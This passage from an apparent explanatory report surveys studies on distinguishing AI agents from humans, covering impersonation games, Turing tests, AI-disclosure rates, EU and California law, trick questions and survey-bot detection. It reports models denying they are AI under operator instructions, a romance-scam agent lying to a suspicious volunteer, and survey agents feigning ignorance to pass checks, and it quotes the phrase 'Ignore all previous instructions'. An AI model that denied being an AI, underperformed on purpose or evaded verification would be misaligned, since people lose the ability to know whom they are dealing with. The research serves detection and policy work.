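An agent with someone's messages can also copy how that person writes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?* with the Personal Imitation Game. Like Turing's original game, it has three players, but here they all know one another. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with a target, whose name the interrogator knows, and an impersonator pretending to be the target. The two appear under the aliases X and Y, and the interrogator then has to say which is which.

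The researchers first ran the game with 30 people in ten groups of three, and the players in each group took turns in each role. They discussed how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or deal with a bomb in a museum. If the interrogator guessed correctly, the interrogator and the target each won $5. Otherwise the impersonator won $10. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds (56.7%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

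People could barely recognise their own friends, but the rules had removed the easiest way to do it. The researchers warned players that anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic would forfeit the round's prize. Their example of a question that would trivialise the game was "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Anna's father would want to ask this kind of question. The game therefore tests how well someone can imitate a friend's style and personality, and provides almost no evidence about shared secrets.

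The team then built a system to imitate the lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and had access to 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, a 2,400-word autobiography, his scores on a personality test and notes on his writing style. Before each reply, the software retrieved the 50 chunks of old messages most relevant to the current chat. The researchers did not train the model further, and each call to it cost about four cents.

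Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for an average of six and a half years, played against the system without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds the system played the author while one of his friends tried to impersonate him, and the interrogators chose the system seven times. In another twenty rounds the system played against the author himself, and the interrogators chose him thirteen times.

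Neither result differs reliably from a coin flip (*p* = 0.34 and *p* = 0.26). To pass the usual 5% threshold, the system would have had to win 9 of the 10 rounds against friends, and the author would have had to win 15 of the 20 rounds against the system. The setup may have put the author at a disadvantage, because he was typing in two chats at once while a separate copy of the system handled each one. But the friends had already read the system's messages in an earlier round, which may have helped some of them.

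Some friends noticed that the system overdid his habits. One complained about too many emojis, and another counted three messages that began with "Yo bruh". When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it.

A shared memory still came up in one round. A friend who correctly picked the author said that he had mentioned New Orleans, where they had gone for a bachelor party. The system received the same exchange and did not pick up on the reference. That is weak evidence that agents can't use shared memories, because the researchers had instructed the system to stay on topic and had removed names from the archive to protect people's privacy, and a scammer would do neither.

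### Judges who could ask personal questions

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the father's situation. The researchers recruited 114 people who knew at least one of 12 volunteers and had them chat by text for three minutes with either the volunteer or an AI imitating that person. Some conversations began with general topics, such as pineapple on pizza, and others with personal ones, such as a favourite vacation. Participants could ask trick questions.

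The best imitation passed as the real person in 44.44% of its conversations. It was a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the volunteer's messages and connected to a searchable memory of that person's life. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same kind of memory and a sample of the person's chats but no extra training, passed 25% of the time, and GPT-4o only about 5%. The real volunteers passed 70.53% of the time, so their acquaintances mistook them for an AI in nearly three out of ten conversations. A father who judges text messages by whether they "sound like Anna" can expect to doubt the real Anna fairly often.

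Judges who rarely texted with the volunteer did poorly, even if they were siblings or good friends. If Anna and her father mostly talk in person, he may know her very well and still have little idea how she types.

The searchable memory seemed to help on personal topics. On a seven-point scale of how human the partner seemed, the trained model scored 4.17 on these topics with the memory and 3.50 without it, although the scores are too noisy to be sure of the difference. The researchers also showed how an agent could use a memory without being asked about it. They had a model pose as someone seeking money, and it told "mom" about a car crash and apologised about the car, which she and dad had helped to buy the year before. A parent might take a detail like that as proof of identity and not ask any questions.

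*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges who knew the person being imitated with judges who didn't. A volunteer supplied 72,652 private messages from about ten years, and the researchers used them to build five imitations on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The volunteer and the imitations answered the same prompts, and the judges ranked the replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

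The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, and its lead over the best imitation was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006). The strangers preferred one imitation's replies to the real ones (*p* < 0.000001). That imitation could look up old messages, but the researchers had not trained it on the volunteer's style, and the friends ranked systems of this type among the worst. So an imitation can seem more authentic than the real replies to people who have never met the person, even if it seems wrong to the person's friends.

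This is reassuring for the father but worrying for anyone who has to verify a stranger, such as a bank clerk. But there were only 12 judges and one volunteer, and the judges ranked single replies and could not ask follow-up questions. Both studies also used models that are now far behind the best ones, so an agent built today would probably imitate people better.

### "What color's the wall?"

In the study by Shi and colleagues, judges who asked about current events, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show, consistently caught the AI. Questions about where their partner was or what conditions were like there also worked. The models had no information about events after their training. An agent that can search the web can answer a question about the halftime show, so judges would have to ask about facts that are both recent and local.

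Schoolchildren worked this out for themselves in DoppelBot, a game that Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues tested at a summer camp (*Detecting AI Impostors*, 2026). Three to five pupils chat under code names with an equal number of AI doubles, each pretending to be one of the pupils. After each 100-second round, the pupils vote on whom to eliminate, and they win if they remove all the AIs. The doubles start with a few details, such as each pupil's name, hobby and a fun fact, and copy the pupil's writing style as the chat goes on. Before the second day of play, the pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, which made the doubles more like them.

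The pupils still got better at spotting the AI doubles, with the share of votes that correctly went to an AI rising from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second (*p* = 0.10). Over the same period, messages that relied on information the AI lacked rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the total. One pupil asked for a full last name. Another typed "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" and asked a double how many people were in the chat. The double answered six, although the pupils knew only three of the players were human.

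The study can't show that these questions caused the improvement. The pupils also coordinated their votes more on the second day, when the share of messages doing so rose from 12.6% to 24.4%, so some may have voted correctly by following a friend. The change in accuracy was not significant at the usual threshold, although a separate analysis of 215 individual votes, which allowed for differences between players, did find a significant improvement. Two researchers who read the full transcripts identified the AIs about equally well on both days (91.9% and 92.3%), which suggests that the doubles had not become easier to spot.

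The doubles ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the study came out, and they had some obvious habits, such as writing messages that averaged about 33 characters, while the pupils' averaged fewer than nine. A newer model instructed to keep its messages short would be harder to detect by style. However capable it was, it still couldn't identify the colour of the wall unless the agent received that information.

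The wall question works because everyone in the room can see the answer and the doubles can't. But each double receives the whole chat, so once one pupil types "beige", all the doubles can too. The pupils could get round this by revealing their answers at the same time, or by asking each player about a different object. An agent with access to a laptop camera or a helper in the room could still pass either version of the test.

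The person asking must also be able to check the answer. The pupils could do this because they were sitting together, but Anna's father doesn't know what colour the walls are in the police station, or whether she is in one. If he asks about the weather there, an agent can look it up. He could ask about something Anna saw in his kitchen on Sunday, such as what is on the windowsill, and she could answer from memory. But if her mother has since sent her a photograph of the new plant on the windowsill, an agent that can read Anna's messages could answer too.

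## Asking whether the other party is an AI

Anna's father could also ask the caller, "Are you an AI?" This question requires no shared past, so a bank clerk or a forum moderator can ask it of a stranger. But it is also the easiest check to pass, because any language model can answer "no" without being told a secret such as the colour of a wall. The question works only if the agent answers truthfully, which depends on how its developer trained it and what its operator told it to do.

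Operators instruct a model through a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts and the other party normally never sees. A bank might use one to tell a model that it is a customer service representative and should keep its replies short. Developers train models to follow these instructions because few companies would build a product on a model that ignored them. Developers also train models to say that they are AIs, and several experiments have tested what models do when the system prompt conflicts with this.

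### What people ask when they are unsure

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, built *RealityTest* (2026) to find out how people ask whether they are talking to an AI and how models answer. In a survey of 503 people in the UK, 63% said they had been unsure at some point whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly when contacting customer service. The researchers then gave about 750 people in 49 countries a series of imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out if the other party was an AI. They collected 3,152 replies, typed or spoken in five languages.

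Only 31% of the replies asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), and 11% asked for something that software might be unable to do, such as a video call. About 3% tried to trick a model into dropping its role, which the next section covers. The largest group, 37%, did not probe. They carried on with the conversation, ended it, or asked something else, such as where the caller had got their number.

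Participants asked directly whether the other party was an AI less often in the dating, social media and financial scam scenarios than in the customer service ones. The researchers suggest that the question could offend a real match on a dating site. Anna's father has a stronger reason to hold back, because he would be putting the question to a sobbing daughter. He may also not think to ask, whereas the researchers had told participants to find out.

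### How often models admit it

The researchers asked 17 text models and six speech models the direct questions. Each model had a system prompt that gave it a role, such as a bank's customer service representative, and did not mention disclosure. Only a clear statement that the speaker was an AI counted as disclosure.

The rate at which text models disclosed that they were AI ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30%. The speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. Across all graded replies, models claimed to be human in 35% and gave an evasive answer in another 20%.

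The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation between text replies, while the choice of model explained 18%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time when asked with the least effective wordings. When the researchers repeated a question word for word in a new conversation, they usually got the same kind of answer. So a father who doubts a "no" would probably do better to rephrase the question than to repeat it.

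Disclosure also depended on the setting. Text models disclosed that they were AI 72% of the time in information-collecting roles, but only 23% of the time in financial scam scenarios. Speech models did so 13% of the time in a scam scenario. None of these system prompts included an instruction to hide anything. The role alone was enough to make disclosure least common in the kind of call Anna's father is worried about.

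Indirect questions can be even less reliable. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 downloadable models four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired it. With no role, or as a plain AI assistant, the models mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of their answers. When the system prompt made them a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a musician or a small business owner, the figure fell to 36.2%. In the neurosurgeon role, only 3.8% of first answers mentioned it, and some claimed a medical school education and a surgical residency. Diep never asked "Are you an AI?", so the results are only weak evidence of how models answer the direct question. But they suggest that the 18% of people who ask about the other party's life may get a convincing biography.

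Diep also tried to increase disclosure by adding instructions to the neurosurgeon prompt. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The models were therefore able to disclose that they were AIs while playing the role, and one sentence from the operator made them much more likely to do so.

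### One sentence in the system prompt

A sentence in the instructions can also make a model less likely to disclose that it is an AI. *RealityTest* varied the instructions for the three text models and three speech models that had disclosed most often. These models disclosed in 75% to 91% of conversations when given no role and in 52% to 78% when given one. Telling them to stay in character lowered the rate further, and adding "Never say you are AI" cut it to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no role to under 5% with that instruction.

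Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, found the same pattern with a different set of models. They tested six text models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, with 20 wordings of the question and 35 system prompts, repeating each combination ten times, for 7,000 trials per model. As helpful assistants, all but one of the models disclosed that they were AIs nearly every time. When the prompt only gave the model a name, a sex and an age, most disclosed less than 50% of the time. When it also told them not to say they were AIs, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Even with "Always disclose you are AI when asked" added to the start of that prompt, disclosure stayed below 25%.

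In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent would admit to being an AI in a simulated romance scam. The agent's instructions included a persona, a daily agenda for building trust and an order not to reveal that it was an AI. They gave these instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five questions, 20 times each. In one of the questions, they said that using AI to deceive people was unethical and told the model to admit what it was. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 replies. If the trials were independent, each model's true disclosure rate could still be up to about 3%, which is too low for a victim to rely on asking.

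The same agent spent a week texting 22 volunteers, who believed they were getting to know two people. One volunteer became suspicious and asked the agent whether he was using AI to answer. The agent said he was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. Asking did harm in this case because the denial removed a correct suspicion.

Gressel and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in August 2025. *RealityTest*, published in 2026, found that one sentence was still enough to suppress most disclosure in the best-performing models. The newest models it tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their successors may behave differently. Disclosure rates can change a great deal between models from the same developer. In the role-playing test, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI only 13% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.1.

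### Why "yes" says more than "no"

Humans have little reason to claim to be software, so a "yes" is strong evidence that the other party is an AI, even if few AIs give that answer. A human would say "no", but so would an agent instructed to say it.

Let *p* be the chance, before asking, that the other party is an AI. Let *d* be the chance that an AI says "yes", and *h* the chance that a human says "yes" as a joke or out of annoyance. If we count every other reply as a "no", Bayes' rule gives:

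*P*(AI | yes) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

*P*(AI | no) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*))

The table below takes *d* from the experiments and uses invented figures for the other two, with *p* at 50% and *h* at 1%.

| The AI | Chance that it says "yes" | Chance of an AI after "yes" | Chance of an AI after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in a role | 92% | 99% | 7% |
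| Claude Opus 4.6 in a role | 66% | 99% | 26% |
| Mistral Large in a role | 8% | 89% | 48% |
| Lowest rate in *RealityTest* with an order to hide | 3% | 75% | 49% |
| Romance-scam agent | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A "no" would be quite reassuring if the father knew that the caller was either a human or Claude Haiku 4.5 with no instruction to hide that it is an AI. But he doesn't know which model might be calling or what its instructions are, and a scammer's agent belongs in the last two rows, where a "no" gives him almost no information. At a disclosure rate of 3%, a "yes" is still informative, although he will hardly ever hear one. In the last row, only humans who are joking say "yes".

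If Anna's assistant rings her father, gives the codeword and answers "yes" when he asks whether it is an AI, he learns that software is choosing the words, but he still has to find out whether Anna sent it. Hanging up on every caller that admits to being an AI would block legitimate assistants while missing scammers' agents that claim to be human.

A truthful "no" can also mislead. Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked inside romance-scam operations, and all 34 whom they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in the victim's messages and copied out a suggested reply. A worker who does this can truthfully tell the victim that he is human, even though a model wrote much of what the victim has read.

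### Building disclosure into the model

Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train models to disclose that they are AIs whenever someone asks directly, regardless of the system prompt. The usual alternative is a label in the app, such as "AI assistant" above the chat window, but a dishonest operator can leave the label out, and a phone call has nowhere to display it. Watermarks and other hidden marks in AI output can help an investigator afterwards, but a person who doubts a caller needs an answer during the call.

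Role-play is the most obvious difficulty, because many people use AI companions and fictional characters and don't want constant reminders that they are talking to an AI. Gausen and colleagues deal with this by separating what the system is from the part it plays. A model could answer "yes" to "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" and carry on, but would have to say it was an AI if the user asked whether it was human, so the user decides when to interrupt the fiction. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a model would still have to distinguish a sincere question from a line in the story.

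The researchers also considered a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model identify itself. They rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, it would serve non-English speakers poorly, and an attacker would know which response to train out of a model. They prefer that developers reward honest answers about identity during training, include this honesty in the principles that a model learns from, and train the model to resist system prompts that try to suppress it. Developers already use these methods for other safety rules. A separate filter could also check the model's replies, and a developer could update it without retraining the model.

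Training a model to disclose that it is an AI when asked doesn't help people who never ask, and direct questions made up less than a third of the replies in *RealityTest*. A more basic problem is that attackers can choose which model to use. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and train it further until it no longer discloses. Gausen and colleagues say that disclosure is the only mechanism that the people deploying a model can't remove on their own. That claim is too strong for open-weight models, and doubtful even for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the operator controls everything between the model and the phone line. A short program could replace the sentence "I am an AI" with "Dad, it's me."

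The proposal could still make fraud harder. Gausen and colleagues note that an attacker would have to risk exposure or do extra technical work. Criminals also don't always choose the model that would suit them best. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT, and their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Reliable disclosure in the big commercial models would hinder a scammer who wanted the model to chat without a worker, but it would not have stopped these workers, because a person copying out replies can skip any that disclose the AI.

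### What developers and the law require

According to Gressel and colleagues, developers explicitly train models not to impersonate humans, and a central safeguard that users can expect of commercial models is that they will truthfully say they are AI when asked. But both they and the UK researchers found that an operator's instruction often overrides this training, so the father can't treat a developer's rule as a guarantee.

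Disclosure is also a legal duty in the European Union. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed only certain parts of Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) lists the duty for interactive systems among those that started on time. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the only grace period was for older systems to start marking AI-generated content, and it ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

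The law requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI by the start of their first interaction, whether or not they ask, unless it is already obvious. It also exempts some systems that it authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an AI agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If Anna's assistant followed this when it rang her father, it would begin by saying that it was an AI acting on Anna's behalf, although he would still have only its word for this.

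Article 50's disclosure duty falls on whoever provides the finished system. The article does not explicitly cover general-purpose models, so the Commission only encourages companies that supply a model to others to build in disclosure. Gausen and colleagues want disclosure at this model level. The duty covers open-source systems, but not a downloadable model that is only a component of a system. It also doesn't apply when a human properly reviews an AI's reply and sends it as their own.

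Honest providers will mostly comply, so their agents will have said they are AIs before the father can ask. Most of the agents that have not said so by then will belong to operators who told them to hide it, and these agents are the most likely to answer "no".

California's bot law is narrower. According to the California State Assembly's summary, it bars anyone from using a bot to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The law may not cover a bot that poses as someone's daughter and asks for bail money, because it is neither selling anything nor trying to influence a vote, though the scam is still fraud.

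A separate California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to give a clear notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California enacted another law, on customer service chatbots, in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026).

*California AB 410* (2025) came closer to what Gausen and colleagues propose. The bill would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that the bot identified itself at the start and truthfully answered any later question about whether it was a bot or a human. A committee held the bill back on 29 August 2025, according to the page for *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) on LegiScan, a private bill-tracking service.

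## Trick questions aimed at language models

If the caller denies being an AI, Anna's father could ask a trick question, such as how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", which language models often got wrong in 2024. A trick question can work even if the caller lies, because it relies on models and people responding differently to the same message. Few participants in *RealityTest* tried to trick a model into dropping its role, but researchers have tested trick questions much more thoroughly.

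| Challenge | Example | Why a model might give itself away |
|---|---|---|
| A task that models do badly | Count the Rs in "strawberry" | Models process text in chunks, not letter by letter |
| A task that models do too well | Name the capitals of all 50 US states | A model can list them at once, and few people can |
| Role-breaking text | "Ignore all previous instructions" | Models may follow instructions from the other party as well as from the operator |
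| A request that models refuse | Say something obscene | Developers train models to avoid offensive content |

The state capitals question is much easier for an instructed agent than the strawberry question, because passing it means getting most of it wrong, as a human would, while the strawberry question requires a correct answer.

### Counting letters

*Bot or Human?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLAIR, an early collection of trick questions meant to let online services tell a person from ChatGPT with a single question. GPT-3.5 counted four Ts in "eeooeotetto", which has three. Given a letter-substitution rule that turns "peach" into "mango", it answered "mnong". Other tasks included counting the islands on a small map and finding the cats among pictures made of keyboard characters. Many prompts asked for an answer without an explanation, so the model could not write out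 its working.

FLAIR also included questions that people were expected to fail, such as listing the state capitals or giving the square of π. GPT-3.5 gave the square of π to nine decimal places, whereas the example human answer was "I don't know."

The FLAIR examples used a chatbot that was trying to answer correctly, whereas *Are You Human?* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky, 2024) tested models playing a human role. The researchers told each of nine leading models from August 2024 to act as a car salesman or as a rude tax official running a scam. After the model's opening message, they sent one of 210 challenges and checked whether the reply exposed the AI. Forty-five challenges were "explicit", small puzzles with a definite answer, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The other 165 were "implicit" and contained text meant to pull the model out of its role.

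The puzzles exposed the models 78.4% of the time, and the role-breaking text 22.9% of the time. The researchers also gave the puzzles to 93 people online and rejected 37 of the submissions, for reasons such as signs of AI use or finishing too fast. The remaining participants solved 78% of the puzzles.

People failed about 22% of the puzzles. If the other party is equally likely to be a human or an AI, a wrong answer raises the chance that it is an AI from 50% to 78%, and a right answer lowers it to 22%. A verifier who relied on a single puzzle would have misjudged about one party in five, even against the models of 2024.

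Many models ignored the puzzle and went on selling cars or demanding tax. They did better when their only instruction was to solve puzzles, so the difficulty of the puzzle did not explain every failure. The researchers counted an ignored puzzle as a failure, but Anna's father might not, because Anna could also ignore a question about strawberries if she were frightened.

### What a warning changed

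Gressel and colleagues tested each model as a "naive offender", which had only instructions for its role, and as a "robust offender", which also had examples of the puzzles and guidance on staying in the role. The table shows the share of all 210 challenges that exposed the model.

| Model | Salesman, naive | Scammer, naive | Salesman, robust | Scammer, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 34.4% | 9.0% | 18.5% |
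| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 35.9% | 20.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.8% | 78.4% | 43.5% | 60.4% |
| Average of nine models | 43.2% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 28.8% |

On average, the extra instructions halved the exposure rate for the salesman and cut it by about a third for the scammer. Role-breaking text made up more than three-quarters of the challenges, so it probably accounts for most of the drop. The puzzles remained more effective, exposing an average of 74% of salesmen and 83% of scammers across the naive and robust versions. A warning can help a model ignore a stranger's orders, but it can't by itself make the model good at counting letters.

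Newer models and tools have overcome that weakness. Current models can work through a problem before replying, and an agent that can run code can count the letters in any word exactly. Gressel and colleagues had worried that agents with tools would quickly make their puzzles obsolete.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 checks on commercial agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Five of the checks separated agents from people well. Those five relied on agents doing things differently from people or knowing too much, and none assumed that AI was less capable.

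### Telling the model to drop its role

Role-breaking text exploits how a model receives both its operator's instructions and the other party's messages as text, and must select which to follow. In *Are You Human?*, the most effective challenges of this kind combined several tricks in one message and exposed Mistral's model 93% of the time.

These challenges can also make humans look like machines. Gressel and colleagues asked 41 online workers to play the same roles and reply to role-breaking messages, and an AI judge sorted the replies. It classed 52% of the workers as AI. The researchers then found that 20 of the 41 were using language models. Some had replied in fluent Hmong and Zulu, or in base64, an encoding that few people can write by hand. After the researchers removed those workers, the judge still classed 11% of the human replies as AI, mostly because people had given minimal answers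 such as "good" or "sure".

The workers who used AI were human, but the challenge correctly showed that a model had written their answers. This is useful for a forum where it matters who writes the posts.

### Five minutes of free questioning

A judge who can ask anything and follow up on the answers might do better than a fixed list of trick questions. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) tested such judges with Turing's original game. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, played 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

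The AI players included GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, each with two versions of the instructions. The basic version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, explained the game and supplied some recent news. The persona version also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. For Llama, the rates were 56% with the persona and 38% without it. In comparison games without a persona, interrogators chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

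Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with a persona did worse than random guessing, which would have given every AI a rate of 50%. The persona brought the model's behaviour closer to what interrogators expected of a person, without giving the model any new abilities.

Most interrogators didn't use trick questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about both.

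Interrogators were right most often when they said something strange, such as nonsense words, or used role-breaking text. But few tried either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics worked or whether better interrogators chose them. Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate.

### Longer games and other languages

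Interrogators still could not reliably identify the human when they had more time. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people and fixed each game at 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59% of games and Llama in 56%. They chose ELIZA in only 17%, so they were not simply guessing.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text than English and a large gap between its written and spoken forms. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own role instructions and had 36 people judge it against human players, with no time limit. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer so that judges could not use length as a clue. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 wrong and three undecided.

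The researchers scored each questioning strategy from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 as chance. Judges did best when they relied on what they knew about the abilities and limits of language models. They scored 0.29, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). When they relied on language, they scored −0.35. Outdated beliefs about what AI can't do led judges to take colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and they were right in only two.

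Speech may be harder for a machine to fake. In *Human or Machine?*, a 2026 test of spoken conversation, human judges classified 73% of dialogues correctly, compared with 63% for the best AI judge.

A forum could also have software judge its members' text. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly picked the human 96% of the time when the AI player had no persona, but only 59% of the time when it had one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in the wording, was right 89% of the time overall, and the persona made little difference. But it was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which an attentive reader can recognise as a machine. The best judges were also newer than the AI players and may have seen similar text in training.

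### Failing on purpose

Organisations that run online surveys have much the same problem as the forum, because they pay anonymous people for answers and need each answer to come from a human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to test their defences. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a general prompt of about 500 words, and took on a new age, education, income and home state for each trial. Completing a survey cost about five cents.

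Westwood gave the agent six "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard or impossible for most people. They included quoting the US Constitution exactly, writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN and solving a calculus problem. Across 300 trials of each task, the agent declined 97.7% of the time. It always declined the Constitution and FORTRAN tasks, but attempted the calculus problem in 11.7% of trials. Its few attempts across all six tasks came mostly when it was playing someone with a postgraduate degree.

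The same agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of ordinary attention checks, which test whether a participant is reading the questions. Like a careful human, it did well on these checks but declined tasks that most people would give up on. Westwood told it to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of π if it was a language model. It typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models also gave the human answer.

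An agent can pass a letter-counting test only if it can count letters or get help, but any model can pass a reverse shibboleth, a task that models can do and people usually can't, by saying "I don't know". Someone who reads that answer can't tell whether the other party is unable to do the task or has been instructed not to do it. Improving the models doesn't solve this problem, because a more capable model can still give the same answer.

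The 97.7% figure shows what a prepared agent can achieve. It does not estimate how an unprepared agent would behave, because Westwood developed the prompt using questions designed to detect superhuman answers, then left it unchanged for the other tests.

It is harder for an agent to get a believable number of answers wrong than to decline to answer. When Westwood asked for all 50 state capitals, the agent got 74.8% right, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person. Its score did change with its role, to 95.5% as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% as someone who had not finished high school. A researcher who knew how many capitals real people can name might still notice that the scores were too high, but the father has no such figures.

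### Asking for what a model won't say

In another example of refusal, Westwood's agent never agreed with two statements in a questionnaire that measured people's appetite for social chaos. Westwood thinks this was probably caused by the role combined with the model's safety training. A simple change to the prompt fixed the problem, but he kept the original prompt to avoid tailoring it to the test.

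A refusal is weak evidence of a machine when the operator can change the instructions or choose a model that refuses less. It is also weak because people refuse some requests too. For example, many daughters would not repeat an obscenity to their fathers, even to prove they are human.

Agreeing to be rude is weak evidence that someone is human. In experiments by Jones and Bergen, some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA has no safety training to prevent rude replies.

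### Whether new questions can keep up

One counterargument is that verifiers can always invent new questions, so attackers have to prepare for ones they haven't seen. The verifier needs only one question that works. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the threat to surveys and conflates separate risks. One of them works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants.

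The experiment by Zhang and colleagues partly supports the reply. They asked independent experts to build agents that could complete a survey without being caught. The 12 checks caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every check and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught.

However, typing patterns alone caught all six uninformed agents, so their failure doesn't show that the questions would have worked on their own. Better evidence for the questions comes from commercial agents given short instructions that included advice not to reveal superhuman abilities. A multi-part reverse shibboleth caught more than 40% of them, and fewer than 2% of the 211 people who took the survey in person failed it. Two checks that hid instructions in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see, also met this standard,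 though they work only on a web page and not on a phone call.

A trick question becomes less useful for detecting agents as more operators prepare their agents for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new question catches 80% of unprepared agents and 5% of prepared ones, and that 2% of humans fail it. If half of all claimants are agents and none are prepared, a pass lowers the chance that a claimant is an agent from 50% to 17%. Once 90% of the agents are prepared, a pass on the same question lowers that chance only to 47%, even if humans still fail it at the same rate.

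Operators can sometimes prepare an agent without knowing the exact question. Westwood's prompt had no guidance on individual questions, but its general instruction to show ordinary human limits covered all six reverse shibboleths. An agent can say "I don't know" to a question about state capitals as well as to one about chemical elements. To surprise a prepared agent, a verifier may need a new type of question, which is harder to invent than another question of the same type.

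Each new question also needs testing on real people. Zhang and colleagues had to discard some of their checks because more than 16% of the verified humans failed them. Westwood warns that harder tasks could exclude people with less education and those answering in a second language. He expects clever researchers to find questions that trick particular models, but thinks the advantage will be "fleeting".

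Keeping checks secret and varying them can still make attacks more expensive. The agent that evaded every check took an average of 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with 8.2 for humans. Each run cost $6.23, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers vary their checks and keep developing new ones. That could make cheating on surveys unprofitable, but $6.23 would not deter someone who hopes to get thousands of dollars from Anna's father. It might not deter a spammer either, if passing one check gets them a forum account that lasts for months.

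An operator can also keep a person available to answer whatever the agent can't. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT Atlas, which they also gave more detailed instructions. The five best checks detected it in 67% of runs with human help, compared with 100% when the agents worked alone, although a flaw in the survey design may have contributed to the drop. The helper can answer a completely new question as easily as any other person can.

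## CAPTCHAs and the gap between human and machine ability

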